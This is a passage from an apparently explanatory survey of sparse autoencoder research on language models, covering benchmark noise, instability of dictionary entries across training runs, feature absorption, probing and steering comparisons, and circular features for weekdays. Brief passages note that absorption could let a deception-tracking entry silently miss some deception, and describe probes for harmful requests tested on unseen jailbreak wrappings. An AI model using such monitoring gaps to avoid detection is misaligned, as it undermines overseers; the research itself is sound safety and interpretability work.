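They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure. This works only if the measures are precise enough to detect real differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests.

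Repeated runs of the single-entry probing test on the same dictionary gave slightly different scores. Chanin estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the variation, but their own statistical test also found no significant difference. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 sets of labelled examples instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. Repeating the frozen comparison with it would show much more clearly whether training improves this score.

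Chanin also provides some support for probing. In an artificial model with 16,384 known features, dictionaries that matched the true directions more closely generally had better probing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for single features. But the scores didn't separate good dictionaries from very good ones when the test used 16 entries, because nearly all the trained dictionaries scored above 0.99, although their average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

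Two other SAEBench measures did worse. At some settings their scores fell as a dictionary trained longer, and one of them gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either measure.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They trained one dictionary on the input to a layer's neurons and another on the output, then measured how strongly each active input entry affected each active output entry. With 32 active on each side, there are 1,024 possible connections per token. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, far fewer of these were strong in the trained network than in a randomised one, so each output entry depended on a smaller set of inputs.

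With ordinary dictionaries the difference was fairly small. It became much larger when the team added a penalty on strong connections, which encouraged the two dictionaries to find entries with few links between them and barely changed the entries' interpretability scores. The measure depends on what the network computes as well as how its activations look, so it is harder for a random network to match. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and studied one layer's neurons at a time in models of up to 410 million parameters.

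## Two dictionaries trained on the same model

If dictionary entries are the model's own units, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain the same entries, even if training starts from different random values. A larger dictionary or more training data should add entries without replacing the old ones. Researchers have tested all three expectations, and none fully holds.

### Different random starts

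An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting numbers. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries and decomposed the output of one layer's neurons in Pythia 160M.

Entries have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine between partners. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, far closer than chance would produce but well short of identical.

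The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, shared 30 per cent. Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of entries without a match. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the entries in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some entries without a partner had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on an automated test. Its nearest match in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, fired on single characters inside longer words. On average, though, entries that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

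Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries fired on each token, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries with the older ReLU design and a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima (settings that no small adjustment can improve), so different starting points lead to different minima. In the conference version (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), they add that TopK's abrupt cut-off may make this worse. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of the model's features.

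### Entries that recur and entries that don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting values. They used a looser matching rule that ignored the encoder and counted an entry as recurring in another dictionary if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the entry's own direction.

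By this rule, the average entry recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 52 per cent of entries were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Requiring one-to-one pairs barely changed these figures, so the gap from the earlier figure of 42 per cent must come from other differences, such as the model, the place in the model, the smaller dictionary and the lack of an encoder test.

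Unstable entries fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Their descriptions mostly concerned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable entries more often tracked phrases and meanings. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy. The researchers also set entries of each kind to zero, with four unstable entries for every stable one to allow for their rarity. Removing the unstable entries still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

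The unstable entries were more consistent as a group than individually. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space, and the part they occupied in one run also fitted the unstable entries of other runs. Different runs seem to describe the same region using different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example, placing 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries found the 80 nearly every time, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so the data don't determine which two to use.

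The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable entry in a real model. The region in GPT-2 also has many more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, it covers about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so it is less surprising that two runs share it.

In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the entries could still score well, as in earlier controls with random networks, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. That share therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, while the average readability of entries does not.

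### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much data a dictionary needs before its entries stabilize in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. The prediction score measures how much of its performance the model keeps when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

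| Activations | Prediction score, compared with 500 million | Same partner for encoder and decoder | Shared, with both cosines at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 lower | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 lower | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.002 lower | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million activations, the dictionary performs almost as well as the reference, but more than four-fifths of its entries fail the strict test. Agreement on a partner is, by itself, weak evidence that two entries represent the same concept. In another set of dictionaries, an entry for the word "average" in statistical text was paired with an entry for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

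The study gives three example pairs, and in two of them, including this one, both members have the same position number in their dictionaries. This would be unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. If they started from the same values, the table shows only the effect of data, and dictionaries that started from different values would probably agree less.

Koriagin and colleagues found that about 20 million different activations were enough to train a dictionary of 16,000 entries, but they judged this by how well the dictionary reconstructed activations. It takes far more data for the same entries to appear in both dictionaries, and the match may never be complete. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

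### Different sizes

According to Leask and colleagues, a definitive list of units would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested the last two properties on GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting entries from a larger one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the entry duplicated information already there, and the researchers could replace the matching entries with it instead. Entries with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-entry one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning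 Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the result with the rule of thumb that when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the entries in the larger one are new, and the rest express similar information more sparsely.

To test whether a dictionary's entries can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of an entry's pieces and five entries to choose from, it picked the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The pieces also resembled the entries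 of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives the true units and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their entries can be broken into smaller concepts. The small autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that its pieces miss. Einstein is also a concept in the ordinary sense that a person could name him. The study included no very large dictionaries, such as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

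### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower entries replace one broad entry, as happened to San Francisco in the Sonnet dictionaries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in a Gemma dictionary, which had separate entries for words starting with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless because anyone who wants the broad concept can use both entries.

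Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma dictionary had an entry that fired on words starting with S but not on the word "short". An entry for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. This entry fired about five times as strongly as the general entry would have, which made up for the small amount. Removing it damaged Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter more than removing any other entry did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the entry had almost no effect.

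This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let "starts with S" have the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1), so that the word "short" has the activation (1, 1). Two entries with these directions reproduce it by each firing at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" entry has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reproduce the activation alone by firing at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, and the "starts with S" entry doesn't fire. In the earlier example, merging helped only if the combination was common enough to make up for a concept that lost its place. Absorption doesn't displace a concept, because the word "short" always starts with S.

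Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. This matters for safety monitoring because an entry that seems to track deception could miss particular kinds of deception without anyone noticing.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are a response to both problems. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 entries in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

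L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 entries, which form the smallest group, and "short" comes later. The smallest group has to reconstruct the model's activity on the word "short" without the later entry, so its error is larger if "starts with S" doesn't fire. This error pushes "starts with S" to keep firing on "short", and the later entry then needs to add only what is specific to that word.

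On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 entries active per token, the measured rate of absorption fell from 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary to 0.05. One entry per letter was enough to detect a word's first letter, compared with three in the ordinary dictionary. Explained variance fell slightly, from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

Nesting keeps broad concepts intact, but researchers choose the group sizes and so influence which concepts count as broad. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that another run will produce the same entries.

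### When a dictionary can be unique

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can separate independent factors without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data. For example, if two concepts are stored in perpendicular directions and their strengths vary independently along the same bell curve, the activations form a round cloud when plotted as points. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of perpendicular directions fits it equally well, and more data doesn't help identify the original pair.

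Sparsity resolves this ambiguity. If each text contains only one of the two concepts, the points fall on two crossing lines whose directions are those of the concepts. Hillar and Sommer gave a general version of this result in 2015. They assumed that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of known size, that no 2k of these directions are linearly dependent (so none is a combination of the others), and that the data include enough different combinations. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data just as sparsely must be the same one, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The second condition involves 2k directions because, if two different sums of k directions gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave up to 2k directions that cancel out.

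Real activations may break each of these conditions. Nobody knows the right dictionary size, and dictionaries leave a good part of the variance unexplained, so the sums aren't exact. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which is why the 20 features in the plane failed to recur. Concepts that always occur together also limit the combinations in the data. For example, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the data can't rule out the absorbed version.

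The theorem also describes a best solution but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Ghosh and colleagues make this explicit in a theorem about dictionaries trained on different amounts of data. The dictionaries' entries converge if the objective is the same, the data are plentiful, training gets close to the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features. The last condition assumes the uniqueness that is in dispute. When two real dictionaries disagree, the theorem implies that at least one of these conditions has failed, but not which one.

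### Counting to millions

This makes the number of entries a poor estimate of the number of concepts. Each of the nine Pythia dictionaries had 32,768 entries, and about 35 per cent of them had no match in any other run. Pooling all nine would give more than 100,000 entries that appeared only once, even though every dictionary was trained on the same model and the same data.

Size also inflates the count. If a third of the entries are new each time a dictionary doubles, the new entries from every size add up to at most two-thirds of the final total. For the largest Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million alive entries, that is at most 8 million. If only 30 per cent of its entries recurred, as in Llama, about 3.6 million would recur. Both figures are still in the millions, but they are extrapolated from far smaller models and dictionaries. Sonnet's dictionary also used the older ReLU design,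 which is more stable. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of a ReLU dictionary's entries were stable, compared with 52 per cent for a TopK dictionary with about as many entries active.

Entries can be stable across runs and still be wrong. That ReLU dictionary explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK one. Absorption lowers the training loss, so two runs could both learn a "starts with S" entry with the same gaps. Instability also doesn't show that the model has no units of its own, because dictionaries can miss features that exist. Most designs missed nearly all the features that Korznikov and colleagues had built into their artificial data.

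Disagreement between dictionaries weakens the count of concepts more than it weakens the case that the model has concept-like structure. The entries that contribute most to the reconstruction tend to recur across training runs, and they largely disappear when the network is random. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled entries from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. One of their ordinary dictionaries had about 8,500 stable entries, more than five times the width of the largest GPT-2. Some of these may be split versions of one concept, but the number of recurring entries is easier to defend as a count of concepts than the size of a single dictionary.

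## Unsupervised dictionaries against labelled data

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers often check dictionaries against concepts that people have labelled. For example, a linear probe learns a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, using labelled examples of both. If a dictionary has isolated harmful intent without labels, one entry or a few should detect it about as well as the probe. Turning up such an entry should also steer the model about as well as a direction learned from labels.

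Both methods use labels, either to train the probe or to pick the dictionary entry. A probe can use any direction, while the labels can only select a direction the dictionary already contains, so the probe should do better on data like its training set. The researchers who ran these tests hoped that dictionaries would do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe can rely on accidental features of the training examples, such as their punctuation, that a classifier built from a few meaningful entries might ignore.

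If a probe still works on unfamiliar data, the activations contain information about the concept. If a single dictionary entry does nearly as well, the dictionary has isolated the concept. Showing that the entry is the best tool for a task requires a separate comparison, because a probe or a plain instruction to the model may work better even when the entry matches the concept.

### Harmful requests

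In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on requests with harmful intent. They read activations from a middle layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a safety-testing collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. They also made some dangerous-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

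The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, which used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the probes had never seen. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the test data.

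Most single dictionary entries did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 entries fitted that data well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples, the reverse of what the team had expected. The team had trained the dictionaries on ordinary text, so it trained them further on conversations. This closed about half the gap, and in some cases the best single entry came close to the linear probe.

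The team also trained a probe on the dictionary's copy of each activation. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Further training on conversations reduced the second gap only to 0.039. Some of the information that helps a probe handle new jailbreaks is therefore in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

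The information about harmful intent was clearly present, but the dictionaries had not cleanly isolated it. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. The dictionaries may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, and they may also have entries for accidental patterns that fit the training data just as well.

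The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment does not test how well a dictionary breaks down activations. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data, because relying on only a few concepts does not necessarily improve a classifier. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, replied that he would have accepted a dictionary that performed nearly as well as the probe. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

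Another commenter suggested that a model's idea of harm might differ slightly from the labellers'. A probe can learn the labellers' idea, while a good dictionary entry would capture the model's. The commenter proposed testing whether entries predict the model's behaviour, such as refusing a request. This would be a better test of whether dictionaries recover learned concepts, since those concepts need not match anyone's labels.

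The harmful-intent result was one of several reasons DeepMind's team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Dictionaries had also given disappointing results on other practical tasks, and researchers had found faults such as absorption and entries that miss many instances of their concept. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. They planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models. They kept dictionaries as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

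### 113 labelled tasks

Harmful intent might be an unusually poor fit for dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, including recognising front-page headlines, basketball players' names and happy tweets.

One study compared two procedures a practitioner might use to choose a probe for each of 113 tasks. The first tried five standard kinds of probe on the raw activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. The second also tried dictionary probes, built from the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the two answers. It picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the tasks, and its average score on the test data was slightly lower than the first procedure's.

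The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour dictionaries. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. They often did worse than an ordinary probe on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

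In one of those eight, an entry recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the entry was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. The English score had made the entry look better than it was. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the bridge in several languages, so entries can differ greatly in how much of a concept they cover.

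Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset. They used each dictionary entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used activations at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes beat standard ones on 2.2 per cent of tasks with last-token activations and 19.6 per cent with highest activations. The 19.6 per cent figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the standard probes could also use the whole prompt, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing dictionary probes with standard probes that used only the last token.

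In one case, a single entry did beat the probes. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, an entry seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the entry was more accurate than a probe on 128 entries, which in turn was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe probably did worse because it had learned some of the labellers' mistakes. However, the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the mislabelled sentences.

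Across eight dictionary designs trained on Gemma 2 2B, more recently published designs tended to have slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is.

### Labelled tests as a benchmark

*SAEBench* (2025) turned tests of this kind into a standard suite for comparing dictionaries. Besides probing and automated descriptions, it measures absorption and how well removing entries makes a model forget a subject. One test trains a probe on data biased so that, for example, every doctor is a man. It then removes the entries most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Another removes the entries that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether probes for other professions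 still work.

Chanin advises against using these last two tests. He also tried the suite on four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in the number of nested groups, training each version three times. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers who use the suite to choose between similar designs may therefore be choosing one that scored better by chance.

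The suite's newer probing test uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. On a Gemma dictionary of about 65,000 entries, a probe using one entry was right 76 per cent of the time, and a probe using five was right 80 per cent of the time. Some of the tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines, are hard for any method, so these figures don't show how far the entries fall short of a probe on the raw activations.

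### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic descriptions of dictionary entries. This should have favoured the dictionary, provided that the descriptions were right.

For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the researchers paired these with texts that didn't, giving 144 training examples in total. The detection test also had harder examples that used a related word in a different sense.

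To test steering, the researchers gave each model ordinary instructions and tried to make its answers include the concept. Another model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" gets 0.

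| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

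The dictionary's poor detection score came largely from the automatic descriptions of its entries. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used the labelled examples to choose an entry for each concept, so the dictionary often had a better entry than the one whose description matched. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even the better entries may have been responding to vocabulary.

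Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionary entries, and using labelled examples to choose an entry did not improve its steering. But Davarmanesh and colleagues showed with their 512 concepts that labelled directions can steer well with a better method.

Prompting won easily, which is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The dictionary is therefore a poor choice for anyone who only wants a model to mention baseball, but we can infer little from this result about whether the model has a separate concept of baseball.

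### Choosing entries more carefully

If wrong descriptions caused much of the gap, better ones should narrow it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, described entries using tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. An entry matched the tag "baseball", for example, if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts about baseball and seldom did so in other posts. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

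They repeated this for 11 forums at two layers of Gemma 2 9B and scored the steering with AxBench's method. On several forums the entries did about as well as LoRA had in the original study, although prompting was still ahead. Entries with their original automatic descriptions did about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had found. Leaving out the filter for effects on the output hardly changed the results, so entries chosen only by the text that activates them tended to have the effects their tags predicted. This is better evidence that the entries isolate concepts than a detection score alone, which an accidental pattern can produce.

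The LoRA score is not directly comparable because it came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, not the forum tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on those concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their result shows that some entries steer well when someone identifies them correctly, but not how many concepts have such an entry.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

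In all these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are most useful when researchers don't know this in advance. A probe can detect whether a text mentions dogs, but it can't show what makes people click on a headline unless someone first suggests possible answers. A dictionary provides thousands of candidates, and the researcher can keep those that predict the outcome.

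Movva and other researchers trained a dictionary on numerical summaries of headlines, selected the entries that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly, grouping texts by topic or counting phrases, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

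Researchers can then check such a hypothesis without the dictionary, by labelling headlines for the concept directly. An entry that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right idea, though it would be a poor detector. Peng and colleagues also cite a study that found the larger of two models from the same family was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Another study used a dictionary to look for patterns in the human judgements that developers use to train chat models, and found that people often preferred toxic replies.

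This defence supports only part of the original claim, because a dictionary can suggest good hypotheses without matching the model's own concepts one for one. The discoveries in the headline study were also about readers, not about the inside of a language model. Smith and colleagues similarly noticed, from an entry for question marks, that all the questions in their data were among the harmless requests, a flaw they might otherwise have missed. They fixed it before training any of the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too.

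One of the DeepMind researchers compared dictionaries to clustering, which sorts data into groups without claiming that the groups are real, and doubted whether dictionaries suggest better hypotheses than methods that use fewer resources. Marks estimated that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's value lies in discovering unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where researchers know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one set of biographies, for example, profession and gender always go together, so labelled examples cannot separate them. His team had used dictionary entries to remove gender from a classifier trained on such data. But other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so he thought the task had been easier than it looked.

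### Dictionaries for whole passages

Dictionaries that read one token at a time are also awkward for discovery. If 100 entries fire on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations, many of them about spelling or grammar. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described training a dictionary on the residual stream averaged over each turn of a conversation, so that a whole reply has only about as many active entries as a single token usually does.

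One test on Qwen 2.5 7B compared an ordinary dictionary with a turn-averaged one, using real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The most active entries in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active entry in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the model's work would want to know.

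Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two dictionaries and chose the turn-averaged entries as the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it used the active entries to identify a turn out of ten, it was right 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged entries and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, which often name a specific word or phrase. Averaging over a turn makes its general character easier to see but loses detail.

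Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested a related idea on ordinary text with Qwen3.5 9B. They split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations in each chunk. One dictionary learned to reproduce a chunk's own average. Another learned to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model had processed separately:

L = ½(‖ŷ(A) − B‖² + ‖ŷ(B) − A‖²)

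A and B are the averages for two neighbouring chunks, and ŷ(A) is the dictionary's prediction from A. The loss also has a small term to revive dead entries. A chunk's subject helps to predict the next chunk, but its exact wording rarely does, so training favours a dictionary that leaves out wording.

The researchers drew 1,000 entries at random from each dictionary. An entry passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In an ordinary dictionary, 17.2 per cent passed, compared with 34.8 per cent in the one that reproduced its own chunk. Each dictionary had 65,536 entries, so that is about 11,000 and 23,000 entries, though several entries may cover the same concept.

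The chunk dictionary also did better at detecting backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning to try another. Ordinary dictionaries often rely on cue words such as "wait", which can also appear where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". After the researchers removed the cue words, the two ordinary dictionaries found less than 5 per cent of the backtracking, while the chunk dictionary found 66 per cent.

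The dictionary that predicted neighbouring chunks did best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its first five choices 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the better of the ordinary dictionaries. Wang and colleagues had trained it to do something very similar, so the backtracking result is more informative, although it concerns a concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. The entry for wrong answers to number puzzles is closer to a real discovery, but it comes from a single conversation.

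## Concepts that are not single directions

Probes and dictionary entries both treat a concept as one direction. That suits a concept like sarcasm, which can be strong, faint or absent. A day of the week is different, because it takes one of seven values in an order that starts again after Sunday. Two numbers can hold all seven if the days sit evenly around a circle, with day n at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

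If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Identifying a day takes both of its coordinates, because two days can share one of them. For example, Monday (day 1) and Saturday (day 6) both have the value 0.62 on the first axis.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that are not single directions in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They grouped dictionary entries whose directions were close together, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and months. The distance from the centre varied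 with the strength of the concept, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

A shape counted as one concept only if no rotation of the axes split it into parts that varied independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that were never active together, as dog breeds might be. Real data never fit this definition exactly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 entries by how close they came. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

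The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. The plane found through the dictionary worked slightly less well than one fitted to labelled prompts at the same layer, but carried over much better to a neighbouring layer.

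Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circle is the basic unit of the computation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does the sum differently. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February". Copying in the other direction often produced "14" and never a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle for the answer appears at the same token as the addition, but only several layers later.

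The two results are compatible. Moving the point on the circle changes which day the model starts from, so the answer changes regardless of how the model does the sum. The intervention therefore shows that the circle stores the day, but not that the model calculates by rotating the point.

Points on the circle between the days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by less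 than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

### How a dictionary divides a circle

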